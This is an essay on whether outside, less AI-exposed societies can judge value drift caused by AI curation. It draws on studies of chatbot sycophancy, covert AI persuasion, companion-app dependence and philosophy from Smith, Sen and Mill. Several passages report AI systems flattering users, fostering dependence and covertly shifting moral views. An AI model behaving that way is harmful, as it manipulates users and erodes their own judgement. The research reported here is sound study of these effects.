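# Outside cultures as judges of value change in societies shaped by AI

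## Why a society may misjudge a change in its own values

AI systems choose, rank or write a growing share of what people read, watch and hear, and many people now talk to them daily. Here, "AI curation" covers all of this, including video feeds that pick what plays next, chatbots that summarise the news, and companion apps that act as friends. Over the years, AI curation may change a society's values, such as how much its members prize privacy, family or the company of other people. Value drift is a change in values that the members did not choose through reflection. It can be good or bad, and values drifted long before computers existed, sometimes for the better.

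The people who would ordinarily judge whether a change in a society's values was for the better are the same people whose values have changed, and they may well approve of the result. One proposal is to ask people elsewhere who have lived much less under AI curation whether they see the change as a loss. But there must first be some reason not to rely on the society's own judgment.

### How a culture could drift without its members minding

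*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument from which much of the later debate starts. It treats culture as something that evolves, with beliefs, practices, values and works of art as "cultural variants" that compete to spread. Some variants, such as recipes, currencies and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help people. Others spread more like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion.

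Until now, both sorts of cultural variant have needed human carriers, which roughly limited the damage they could do. Variants that helped their carriers tended to spread because the carriers did well, and variants that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. These checks did not make culture good. Kulveit and colleagues grant that history is full of ideologies that were excellent at preserving themselves and terrible for people.

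AI weakens both. The printing press and the camera changed how culture travelled, but people still had to make it, pass it on and take it up. AI systems could eventually do all of that. Once machines can write an ideology, recommend it and repeat it to one another, it can persist without doing its human audience any good, and it can survive the failure of a human community that holds it. AI systems can also try out new variants faster than a society can learn to resist the harmful ones. They can win people over without deceiving them, by offering unlimited patience and affection, which are scarce among humans.

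This argument is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. So a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm in this case was small.

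In a footnote they add a complication: culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, focuses on this complication and calls it the "reflexivity problem". People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture, so drift "may never trigger the subjective experience of loss" that would make them resist. They would simply find that they wanted different things. Sahoo describes three ways AI systems could cause this drift: by producing culture, by selecting which parts of it reach people, and by replacing the human partners with whom people argue and work out what they believe. He thinks the third has the deepest effect, and concludes that safeguards, several of which he designs, must be in place before the drift begins.

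As it stands, the reflexivity problem would cast doubt on every culture's approval of itself, because every culture forms the preferences by which its members judge it. A literate society judges reading by tastes that reading gave it, yet hardly anyone takes this as a reason to distrust literacy. Kulveit and colleagues note that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western regard for individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, but that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects the welfare of the people who live by it. People's approval of a change is therefore suspect if they would have approved whether the change was good or bad for them, but not merely because some process shaped their approval.

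### Societies A and B

Suppose that over twenty years, most people in a hypothetical society A have come to prefer AI companions to friends. A is the exposed society, meaning its members live largely under AI curation. They endorse the change, in the sense that they are glad of it. In society B, few people use AI companions, and people there call what happened in A a loss.

The case exaggerates something real. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that a third of a representative sample of 2,028 British adults had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous twelve months, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products made for companionship.

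The proposal to consult outsiders then comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The process in question, AI curation, produced A's endorsement of the change.
2. That process did not form the values of some other populations, such as B.
3. People in those populations can understand the change in A.
4. There is a standard by which they can call the change a loss.
5. They are entitled to say so.

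Therefore people in A should give the outsiders' judgement weight.

If premise 1 is false, the argument is much weaker. The people of A know life with companions first-hand, so their approval would be good evidence that the life is a good one, and B's complaint would seem to come from unfamiliarity. If premise 1 is true, A's gladness is weaker evidence than it seems, but it still does not follow that A has changed for the worse.

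### Evidence that AI use produces its own approval

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something like this in real use in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, "severe" meant that the user systematically handed moral judgement over to the chatbot.

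Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Typically, a user asked "am I wrong?" about a quarrel, the chatbot called the partner toxic or manipulative, and the user accepted that judgment.

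The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were still above average where the transcript showed that a user had taken on false beliefs, but they fell well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, often because those users said they regretted it.

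People seem to like handing over their judgement until they notice that something has gone wrong. That fits premise 1, but less closely than it appears to, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it within the same conversation. The cases it caught were therefore almost certain to get low ratings, and it would have missed anyone who had drifted into new values and was content with them. The researchers found no completed distortion of value judgement in the main sample, and they warn against reading much into that. The results would look much the same whether people like those in A were common among Claude's users or entirely absent.

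The ratings also lack a comparison, since nobody knows what the same user would have thought of a different reply. An experiment can supply one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated a flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than those of a chatbot that did not flatter. The gap was the same whether they read about hypothetical situations or chatted live. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of this kind, so users' preference for agreement could influence the next model, though how strongly is unclear. When Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, the software that scores replies during training, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

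The experiment closest to society A is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. People rated AI support above human support only if they had asked for AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI in future, including those who had wanted a human. In a further study, run with OpenAI, 981 people chatted with an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

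This is a small-scale version of A's change, and exposure caused it. But these people may simply have found that an AI listens better than they had expected. People normally discover that something is good by trying it and then wanting more, and nobody would call the resulting preference suspect.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes it harder to believe that people come to want AI companions simply because they learn that companions are good for them. The researchers adjusted an open model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and 2,028 participants talked to one version or another every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the aloof ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet participants grew sadder about ending the conversations and more inclined to seek AI companionship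 in future, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. If they had simply been learning that companions were good for them, their liking and health should have risen along with their wanting, but they came to want the companionship more while liking it less.

But this result is also a problem for the story about A. In that story, people are glad of the change, whereas Kirk's participants were losing enthusiasm. A society that followed the pattern in this trial would be attached to its companions but somewhat disappointed in them, and people can notice their own disappointment without help from B.

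A preference for one kind of company is also narrower than a society's values, and the evidence on values more broadly is thin. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values, while the others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Afterwards, the people who had chatted put more weight on personal goals relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the values questionnaire. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they tackled without AI. This is consistent with a conversation bringing certain values to mind without changing how strongly a person holds them. The deeper ranking of a person's values usually takes years to change, and no ten-minute experiment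 can show whether thousands of such conversations would change it.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a more durable change in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. Ratings that started out lenient rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and stood at 4.7 two weeks later, while strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Participants found this chatbot no less likeable and no more convincing than a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that they did not notice the attempt. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out,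 but only 26 people contributed to the shift towards strictness, too few to support a firm conclusion about it.

### Evidence that people are harder to move

The best reason to doubt premise 1 comes from a much larger experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it in their daily lives. After four weeks of getting used to it, some participants received a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

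Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This is partly because 40% of the people with the covert version never encountered the argument, even after the researchers had added features to steer conversations towards the economy. But that cannot fully explain the difference, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument moved no further than the others. The weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up in the effect. People with the covert version were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less inclined to go on using it.

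In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI systems reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. But in everyday use, the systems seem to lack the occasion to persuade. This counts against two assumptions a worried reader of Sahoo might make, that slight influences add up and that they go unnoticed.

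The experiment is weaker evidence about society A than the headline suggests, mainly because everyone in it used a chatbot. Velez and colleagues measured what a secret instruction adds to chatbot use, so any change caused by chatbot use itself would have appeared in every group and cancelled out. The change in A is of that kind. Having the conversation alters the preference, so nobody needs to slip an argument for AI friendship into a conversation about something else, and the shortage of openings that limited the covert chatbot doesn't matter. The experiment also lasted eight weeks, while A's change takes twenty years, in which a generation of children would grow up with companions and have no earlier view to defend. The experiment is strong evidence against a version of premise 1 in which a company quietly talks a population into new values, but little evidence against the version in which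 people grow into them through use.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the idea that a society would slide along unopposed. He argues that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes things worse. It leaves out the differences between countries' institutions, which make a uniform slide unlikely, and people's capacity to reflect on what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have fought for rules on the use of AI. When AI acts as a friend or carer, Jedlička expects some people to bond with it and others to feel "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom they sense they are losing. On this view, A would probably split into camps long before most of its members became content.

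This forecast is plausible, and the participants who cooled towards the covert chatbot are a small example of it. But with looms and screenwriting, people stood to lose their living, and Sahoo already grants that people can see such harm. It is much less clear that they would organise against a change that feels pleasant. Jedlička himself allows that some will come to treat intimacy with AI as normal. If those people become the majority, their approval still needs explaining, even if a vocal minority objects.

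Premise 1 therefore needs softer wording: the companions probably influenced A's endorsement enough that much of it would have appeared even if the change were bad. A few weeks of experimental evidence suggest this about a preference for AI company. There is very little evidence about a society's values in general, and certainly not enough for anyone in B to dismiss what people in A say about their own lives.

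## What makes an outsider's judgement evidence

When people in society B call A's turn to AI companions a loss, their judgement is evidence about them, but it is evidence about A only if they would have been less likely to make it had the change been a good one. People who had picked up A's tastes from the same machines would not meet this condition, nor would people who knew A only by rumour. Premises 2 and 3 exclude both groups by requiring that AI curation did not form the outsiders' values and that the outsiders can understand what happened in A. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, because the usual way to understand a society is to live in it.

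### Smith's distant spectators

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people judge their own conduct by imagining how someone with no stake in it would see it. He called this imagined observer the impartial spectator. But he thought people also need real company to judge themselves well. Talking with a friend calms a person who is making too much of a triumph or an injury, and talking with a stranger calms them more, because strangers are less indulgent. Moral feelings therefore go wrong most easily when "the indulgent and partial spectator is at hand" and the impartial one is far away.

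His example is war. Each citizen wants the approval of fellow citizens, who are just as angry, and the fastest way to win it is to injure the enemy. An ambassador who dupes a foreign minister is applauded at home. Neutral nations could judge fairly, but they are so distant that hardly anyone cares what they think. Conflict between factions can be worse, because the few people who stay impartial live among the partisans, who despise them for it.

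Members of Society A are in a similar position to people in a country at war, since nearly everyone whose opinion they care about has changed in the same way. They may also have a new kind of indulgent spectator, in Smith's sense, in a companion app that is available all day and tends to agree with them.

The anger of war distorts judgement only until it passes, but custom can distort it for centuries. Smith's example is the exposure of newborn babies in ancient Greece. In almost every Greek state, parents could abandon an inconvenient child to hunger or wild animals without blame. Smith guesses that the practice began among people who were often too poor to feed both themselves and a child, which he thinks excusable. It outlasted the poverty because everyone had grown up with it. Even Aristotle thought that magistrates should often encourage it, and Plato nowhere objected. Their approval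 was poor evidence that the practice was right, however wise they were, because custom would have led them to approve either way.

Smith thinks custom can excuse a particular practice, however terrible, but cannot corrupt everything. The way people generally live usually suits their circumstances. Hospitality may make the Poles less thrifty, and frugality may make the Dutch less generous, but he sees no great perversion in either. He argues that a society whose everyday conduct was as bad as infanticide could not last a moment.

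On this view, B's judgement would deserve most attention when it concerned something specific, such as leaving a dying parent with only an app for company, and less when it expressed a general dislike of A's way of life. But Smith's reassurance about whole ways of life depends on bad ones collapsing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens this check, because machines can keep a culture going even when it harms people.

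### Why the outsiders have to be real people

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used Adam Smith's imaginary impartial spectator to argue for listening to actual foreigners, first in a 2002 article and then in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He calls impartiality "closed" when only members of the group being judged contribute to the judgement, and "open" when outsiders contribute too. His main example of the closed kind is John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Someone who might turn out to be poor has no reason to favour the rich, so the method removes the bias of self-interest, but it would leave in place any prejudice that everyone in the society shares.

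A citizens' jury in A would have the same weakness. Its organisers could pick the members by lot and exclude anyone who worked for an AI companion firm, and the jurors could deliberate fairly, but most of them would still have come to prefer the company of AIs during the same twenty years.

Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, replies that Rawls allows for outside views elsewhere in his theory, for instance in "reflective equilibrium", the practice of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. If so, Sen was wrong to direct his criticism at Rawls, but it still applies to the jury in A.

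Sen wants foreigners included in the discussion because of what they notice, but he does not propose giving them a vote. The review essay *The Idea of Justice* (2010), named after his book, describes his argument that the US Supreme Court denies itself relevant information when it refuses to consider the arguments European and Latin American courts have made against the death penalty. American judges could assess those arguments without having to trust the courts that made them. People in B may also have arguments that people in A could assess for themselves, for instance that A's children are growing up unable to settle a quarrel.

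But people in B may offer little more than a reaction, and then A's members have to decide how far to trust them. A's members may need some of that trust even to accept a good argument, because they would judge it by the same values that are in question.

None of this requires complete agreement to be useful. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* (Bréban and Gilardone, 2020) explains that Sen thinks people can agree that one state of affairs is worse than another without sharing a picture of the ideal society. B's members therefore don't need a theory of how much friendship a good life contains.

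Golemboski (2018), in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator*, objects that Smith's theory cannot support Sen's use of it. In Smith's account, people learn to judge themselves by finding out how others see them, much as they learn what they look like from a mirror. They then build their imaginary spectator from the standards of the people around them. Golemboski gives the example of a slave owner in Virginia before the Civil War who punishes a slave for refusing to work. A disinterested Virginian of the time would very likely have sided with the owner. Similarly, an Athenian who consulted the impartial spectator would have imagined an impartial Athenian and gone on exposing infants.

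Golemboski's remedy is a conscience that deliberately takes in several moral outlooks. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, thinks that Smith's theory doesn't need this remedy. In Smith's account, people revise their conscience all their lives, and they can do so by mixing with foreigners whose approval they want. Richardson adds that correction can also come from insiders, since some critics of slavery came from the communities that practised it.

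Golemboski's objection does not apply to real foreign judges. Bréban and Gilardone point out that Sen has actual observers in mind, who resemble what Smith called the "man without" more than the imagined "man within". The people of B did not grow up in A, so although they have prejudices of their own, there is no reason to expect the same ones. But they have this advantage only when they speak for themselves. If people in A merely imagine what B would think, they are back in the Athenian's position.

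They also have to evaluate what they hear. Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, doubts that Sen's openness gives people enough to challenge entrenched beliefs, and expects the rival views to persist side by side. In a criticism of Golemboski that Richardson reports, the philosopher David Thunder asks what use several moral standards are to someone who cannot already tell good ones from bad. A person from a racist society who learns an egalitarian society's standards may conclude that the egalitarians are wrong. A's members have the same problem, because they have two verdicts on companions and only their own values to help them choose. One way around this is to ask how likely each verdict was to be reached if it were right and if it were wrong, rather than which one sounds right.

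### How much a verdict should change a belief

Suppose someone has no idea whether the change in A is good or a loss, and gives each a 50% chance. Suppose also that "good" and "loss" have settled meanings, such as people's lives going better or worse. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

A's members endorse the change. If the companions produced much of that endorsement, it was likely whether the change is good or a loss. Suppose it was 95% likely if the change is good and 90% likely if it is a loss. Among 200 societies like A, half with a good change and half with a loss, 95 would endorse a good change and 90 would endorse a loss. Of the 185 that endorse their change, 95 would be right, or 51%. Learning that A's members endorse the change therefore raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 51%.

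B's members are often wrong. Suppose they would reject 70% of changes that are losses and 40% of changes that are good. Over the same 200 cases, half of them losses, they would reject 110 changes, of which 70 are losses. Their rejection therefore raises the chance that a change is a loss from 50% to 64%.

A judge's independence from A is useful only if the verdict also depends on whether the change is a loss. Suppose a judge free of A's influence rejects nearly anything unfamiliar, including 85% of changes that are losses and 80% of changes that are good. A rejection from this judge raises the chance of a loss only from 50% to 52%. A coin toss would be just as free of A's influence and would not change that chance at all.

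What matters in each case is the ratio between the two likelihoods. For B it is 70 to 40, and for the judge who dislikes novelty it is 85 to 80. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, which is Bayes' rule. The same arithmetic shows what the opposite verdicts would be worth:

| Verdict | Likelihood if the change is good | Likelihood if it is a loss | Belief after hearing it |
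|---|---|---|---|
| A endorses the change | 95% | 90% | 51% good |
| A turns against it | 5% | 10% | 67% loss |
| B rejects it | 40% | 70% | 64% loss |
| B approves of it | 60% | 30% | 67% good |
| The judge who dislikes novelty rejects it | 80% | 85% | 52% loss |
| The judge who dislikes novelty approves | 20% | 15% | 57% good |

On these figures, regret within A would be slightly stronger evidence of a loss than B's rejection, because A's members rarely turn against what they have. The participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who became less keen on their companions therefore deserve at least as much attention as outside critics, whose judgements are most useful when insiders nearly all agree.

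Someone who learns that A endorses the change and B rejects it should put the chance of a loss at 62%, if the two societies' errors are unrelated. If a second outside population with B's record also rejected the change, the two rejections together would put the chance at 75%, as long as its mistakes had different causes from B's.

These results depend heavily on premise 1. Suppose the companions had less influence than the example assumes, so that A's members would endorse a good change 80% of the time and a loss only 40% of the time. Their endorsement alone would then raise the chance that the change is good to 67%. B's rejection would raise the chance of a loss from 33% to 47%, so someone who had heard both sides would still lean slightly towards A's view. The experimental evidence on AI companionship covers only a few weeks and does not show which figures are closer to the truth.

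Real figures would have to come from how B reacted to earlier changes whose results are now fairly clear. If B's members once opposed vaccination and girls' schooling as firmly as they now oppose AI companions, their rejection of companions is weak evidence against them. The record would be patchy, and people would argue about which changes had turned out well, but it would at least show whether B ever approves of anything new.

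### The objection that B's values have causes too

Everyone's values have causes. People in B may prefer friends to AI companions because they cannot afford the companions, because their religion forbids them or because state television portrays A as decadent. If the cause of A's approval makes that approval suspect, then it seems that B's disapproval is suspect too, and that A can dismiss B's judgement on the same grounds.

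No judge could meet the standard this objection requires, because every judge has been shaped by something. B only needs to be free of A's particular source of error. Someone who suspects that their kitchen scales read too heavy can check them against a neighbour's. The neighbour's scales were also made in a factory and may have faults, but they are still a useful check if they don't have the same fault.

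Even so, some causes would make B reject the change whatever it had done to A, and each needs to be examined separately. Poverty is one. People often run down what they cannot have, and if B's members are only doing that, their rejection is weak evidence. But poor people may also depend on friends for childcare, loans and help in illness, and so may know especially well what friends are for. Their verdict would then draw on real knowledge of friendship. It might still not apply to A, where people can pay for childcare and nursing, which is Smith's point about manners that suit their circumstances.

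Religion also varies in this respect. Believers whose religion flatly prohibits intimacy with machines would reject companions regardless of their effects, much like the judge with the 85% and 80% figures. Believers whose religion teaches them to care whether anyone visits the sick would object only where the visits had stopped. Hostile state media may do more damage than either kind of religion, since they control what people in B know about A. Viewers who see only reports of lonely deaths would call almost any change in A a loss.

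Comparing groups within B can help separate these causes. If rich and poor, devout and secular, and viewers and non-viewers of state television all see a loss, none of these causes alone can explain the verdict.

A harder version of the objection is that the same kind of cause shapes what people approve of in both societies. A's members like companions and B's members like friends because that is what each group lives with. If everyone merely approves of what they are used to, B would have rejected the change whether it was good or bad, so its verdict is worthless.

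Unlike the taste for AI companions, the taste for friends has survived a very long test under the old check on harmful customs. The makers of companions can also adjust them to win approval. These differences give B's preference some advantage, but only a small one, because the practice of abandoning infants survived the same sort of test for centuries.

The reasoning also applies in reverse. People in A grew up without B's religion or its state television, so their opinion of what those have done to B is evidence that B should weigh. This doesn't imply that less exposed people are wiser in general.

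### How much an outsider needs to know

The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Trying Out One's New Sword* (1981), recalls an anthropologist's story from the *Guardian*. A South American Indian went to a Brazilian town for an operation that saved his life. Back in his village, he strongly criticised how the white Brazilians lived, and the anthropologist called his remarks "a damning indictment of Western civilization".

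Midgley points out that the man had been in the town for about two weeks, and asks whether a modern Westerner could indict the samurai after two weeks in ancient Japan. Her wider argument is against the idea that nobody can judge another culture. She thinks outsiders can produce perfectly good indictments, but that a damning one usually takes longer than a fortnight. "Understanding has degrees," she writes, and intelligent outsiders who keep learning will in some ways have an advantage over the locals.

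How much an outsider needs to understand depends on the criticism. In two weeks, a patient could see whether people greeted one another in the street and whether anyone visited the other beds on the ward. He could hardly learn how families behaved at home, or what the townspeople thought they were working for. Similarly, a visitor to A could soon notice that people in cafés were talking to their phones. To say that this companionship is empty, the visitor would have to know what it is like to have it, which A's members know and most of B's do not.

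John Stuart Mill set a stricter test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, he proposed asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, that one is more valuable. Someone who knows only one of the two is not qualified to compare them. Mill also applied the test to whole ways of life.

This seems at first to favour A, because its older members had years of ordinary friendship before the companions arrived and now prefer the companions. Hardly anyone in B has comparable experience.

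Mill anticipated a similar difficulty, that people who have known what he considered higher pleasures sometimes give them up for lower ones. He replied that people easily lose the capacity for finer feelings when their work and company don't exercise it. They then take the lower pleasure because it is the only one they can still enjoy, so they aren't really comparing the two. Perhaps A's older members have lost the capacity for friendship in the same way.

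But their preference cannot be the proof that they have lost it. Otherwise a critic could disqualify every witness who gave an unwelcome answer, and the test would always confirm the critic's opinion. The critic would need separate evidence. For instance, A's older members might spend several months without companions and among willing friends, and still find that they could not enjoy themselves.

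### Contact brings knowledge and exposure together

Mill's test has a further problem when one of the experiences changes the person who has it. Someone from B who settles in A to find out about AI companions may come home in favour of them, much as participants in the study by Shi and colleagues moved towards AI company. It would be hard to tell whether that person had learned something or their values had merely drifted.

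A toy model makes the trade-off plain. Let *e* stand for contact with A, from 0 for someone who has had none to 1 for someone who has lived exactly as A's members do. Suppose that knowledge of A grows in step with contact, so that it equals *e*, and that independence shrinks in step with it, so that it equals 1 − *e*. A judgement with no knowledge behind it is worthless, and so is one with no independence. It therefore makes sense to multiply the two:

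weight = *e*(1 − *e*)

The weight is zero when *e* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of one quarter when *e* is one half. A two-week visitor with an *e* of 0.1 knows too little about A and gets a weight of 0.09, a little over a third of the maximum. A migrant with an *e* of 0.9 gets the same weight, because someone who has taken up nearly all of A's habits has become too much like the people whose judgement is in doubt.

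The peak falls halfway only because knowledge in the model grows in proportion to exposure. If visitors learn quickly at first, so that knowledge grows as the square root of *e*, the best level of exposure drops to one third. If understanding comes late, so that knowledge grows as the square of *e*, it rises to two thirds. The experiments on AI company cannot show which pattern is right, because they tracked changes in what people wanted much more closely than changes in what they understood.

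The model also assumes that knowledge and exposure always increase together, but sometimes they do not. A person with much knowledge and little exposure would be a far better judge than anyone on this curve.

Migrants who have returned to B could serve as judges. They know A from having lived there, and some of its influence may have worn off since they came home. It is hard to say how quickly that would happen. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured soon faded and the one that Teng and colleagues produced lasted, but neither result is much evidence about tastes acquired over years. Migrants also choose whether to return, and the ones who loved life in A may have stayed.

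The same problem is worse with people who used companions and gave them up. They know both ways of life, as Mill requires, but many will have stopped because they were unhappy, so we would expect them to complain even if companions suited most people. People who lost their companions for an unrelated reason, such as the company going bankrupt, would be better witnesses because they would include both satisfied and dissatisfied users. They could compare the two ways of life once their initial distress had passed.

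Researchers can separate knowledge from exposure more deliberately. They can read conversations, interview users and follow their health for years without using an AI companion themselves, just as doctors can understand a disease they have never had. They would still miss whatever users know only from having the experience. To learn about that, they would have to rely on the same users whose judgement they had set out to check.

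### How accurately people see a society

Psychologists have tested whether people's picture of a society is accurate, though mostly for personality and not for values. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mainly students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. The researchers compared these ratings with questionnaires that tens of thousands of people had filled in about their own personality or that of someone they knew.

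Any two raters agreed only modestly, but the average profile of each culture was very stable, and men and women produced much the same profiles. These were almost unrelated to the questionnaire results, with a median correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Raters also exaggerated the differences between cultures. On a scale where most people score between 40 and 60, they placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian for conscientiousness. When people rated individuals they knew, the largest gap between any two cultures was 8 points.

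These raters were describing their own societies, so the result casts doubt on A's knowledge of itself but is not direct evidence about B's knowledge of A. Terracciano and colleagues also mention earlier studies that come closer to the case of an outsider. In one, people who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines compared the typical American with the typical Filipino. They agreed considerably with one another, but their answers did not match the differences between Americans' and Filipinos' descriptions of themselves. In another, a panel of experts in cross-cultural psychology tried to describe 26 cultures and did no better than chance. Mill's test and the contact model would seem to recommend both groups as judges.

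Foreigners can also share a mistaken belief with the locals. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (2023) gives the example of Italy, where both Italians and foreigners believe that southerners are warm and easy-going and northerners are cold and organised. Direct personality ratings do not distinguish the two groups.

All of these studies treat the questionnaires as the truth. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) argue against this. People rate themselves by comparison with those around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. Someone who is never more than five minutes late may feel disorganised in a very punctual town and reliable in a lax one. Average ratings could therefore hide a real difference between the towns.

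Heine and colleagues found that behavioural and demographic measures that ought to go with conscientiousness correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with what people reported about themselves or their peers. For this trait, at least, the popular beliefs may have been right and the self- and peer reports wrong.

It is less certain that the reference-group effect explains this. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* (2012) tested the explanation by having people rate fictional characters as well as themselves. If standards differed between countries, ratings of the same character should have differed too, but they were broadly similar. So there is still no agreed measure for checking the popular beliefs, and the poor results of the expert panel and the people who had lived in two countries count against them less than they first appear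 to.

The reference-group effect could still matter in A, where everyone's habits change together. If people there gradually saw less of their friends, someone who met a friend once a month could honestly report an active social life. Surveys might show steady satisfaction with friendship throughout the decline. A visitor from B, used to seeing friends every few days, would notice the difference at once.

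The visitor might also exaggerate how A differs from B. Canadians tend to define themselves as "not Americans", and they describe the typical Canadian as almost the opposite of how Americans describe themselves. Yet when people in the two countries rated someone they knew well, the average personality profiles did not differ. People in B could similarly come to think of themselves as the ones who still have friends, and assume that people in A don't.

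A mistaken picture of A weakens an outsider's verdict in the same way that a dislike of novelty does. Someone who believes that nobody in A ever meets anyone will call the change a loss whatever has happened there. Asking people in B what they think of A would therefore produce rather weak evidence. It would be better to give them measured facts about A, such as how often adults see a friend or who sits with the dying, and ask whether those amount to a loss.

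## Which populations are less exposed to AI and what they say

Society B is invented, so anyone who wanted outsiders to judge a real change like A's would need to find real ones. People live outside AI curation for different reasons. Most have no internet access. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that tracks internet use, estimated in November 2025 that 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world, were offline. A much smaller number could get online but belong to communities with rules against it, such as the Amish churches of North America and some Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jewish communities. Others avoid contact with the rest of the world altogether. The campaign group Survival International counted 196 such groups in 2025, most of them in the Amazon.

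The isolated peoples are about as independent of A as anyone can be, but nobody can ask them what they think of it, because contact would end their isolation and has often brought deadly epidemics in the past. They also know nothing about A, which puts them at zero in the contact model. The realistic candidates are people without access, people who abstain by rule, and the many people in poorer countries who are online but use AI little.

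### Chatbots, feeds and second-hand exposure

Most statistics on AI use cover chatbots and similar tools but leave out the recommendation feeds of TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, which reach far more people. The research firm DataReportal counted 5.66 billion social media accounts in October 2025, although some people have several.

A country can have low exposure to AI through generative tools but high exposure through social media. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 8% of working-age Kenyans were using generative AI tools by mid-2025, a third of the American figure. Yet Kenyan internet users report spending around four hours a day on social media, among the highest figures in the world.

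Whether a Kenyan counts as an outsider therefore depends on the change being judged. Someone who watches TikTok every evening and has never opened a chatbot could be a good judge of A's preference for AI companions, but would be a poor judge of a change that feeds may have caused in both countries, such as a greater wish to be famous.

AI can also influence people who don't use it. A farmer with no phone may listen to a radio presenter whose script came from a chatbot, or take advice from a nephew who got it from one. Usage statistics leave this farmer out, and a survey would hardly help, because the farmer can't know where the script or the advice came from. Low use is a more reliable sign of low exposure in populations that depend less on media and relatives from more exposed places.

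### How many people use generative AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in the first three months of 2026. The later figures in the table below come from two news reports on Microsoft's September update, Ifeng's *Microsoft Report* (2026) and RYT9's *Microsoft Reveals Generative AI Use Still Rising Worldwide* (2026).

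| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
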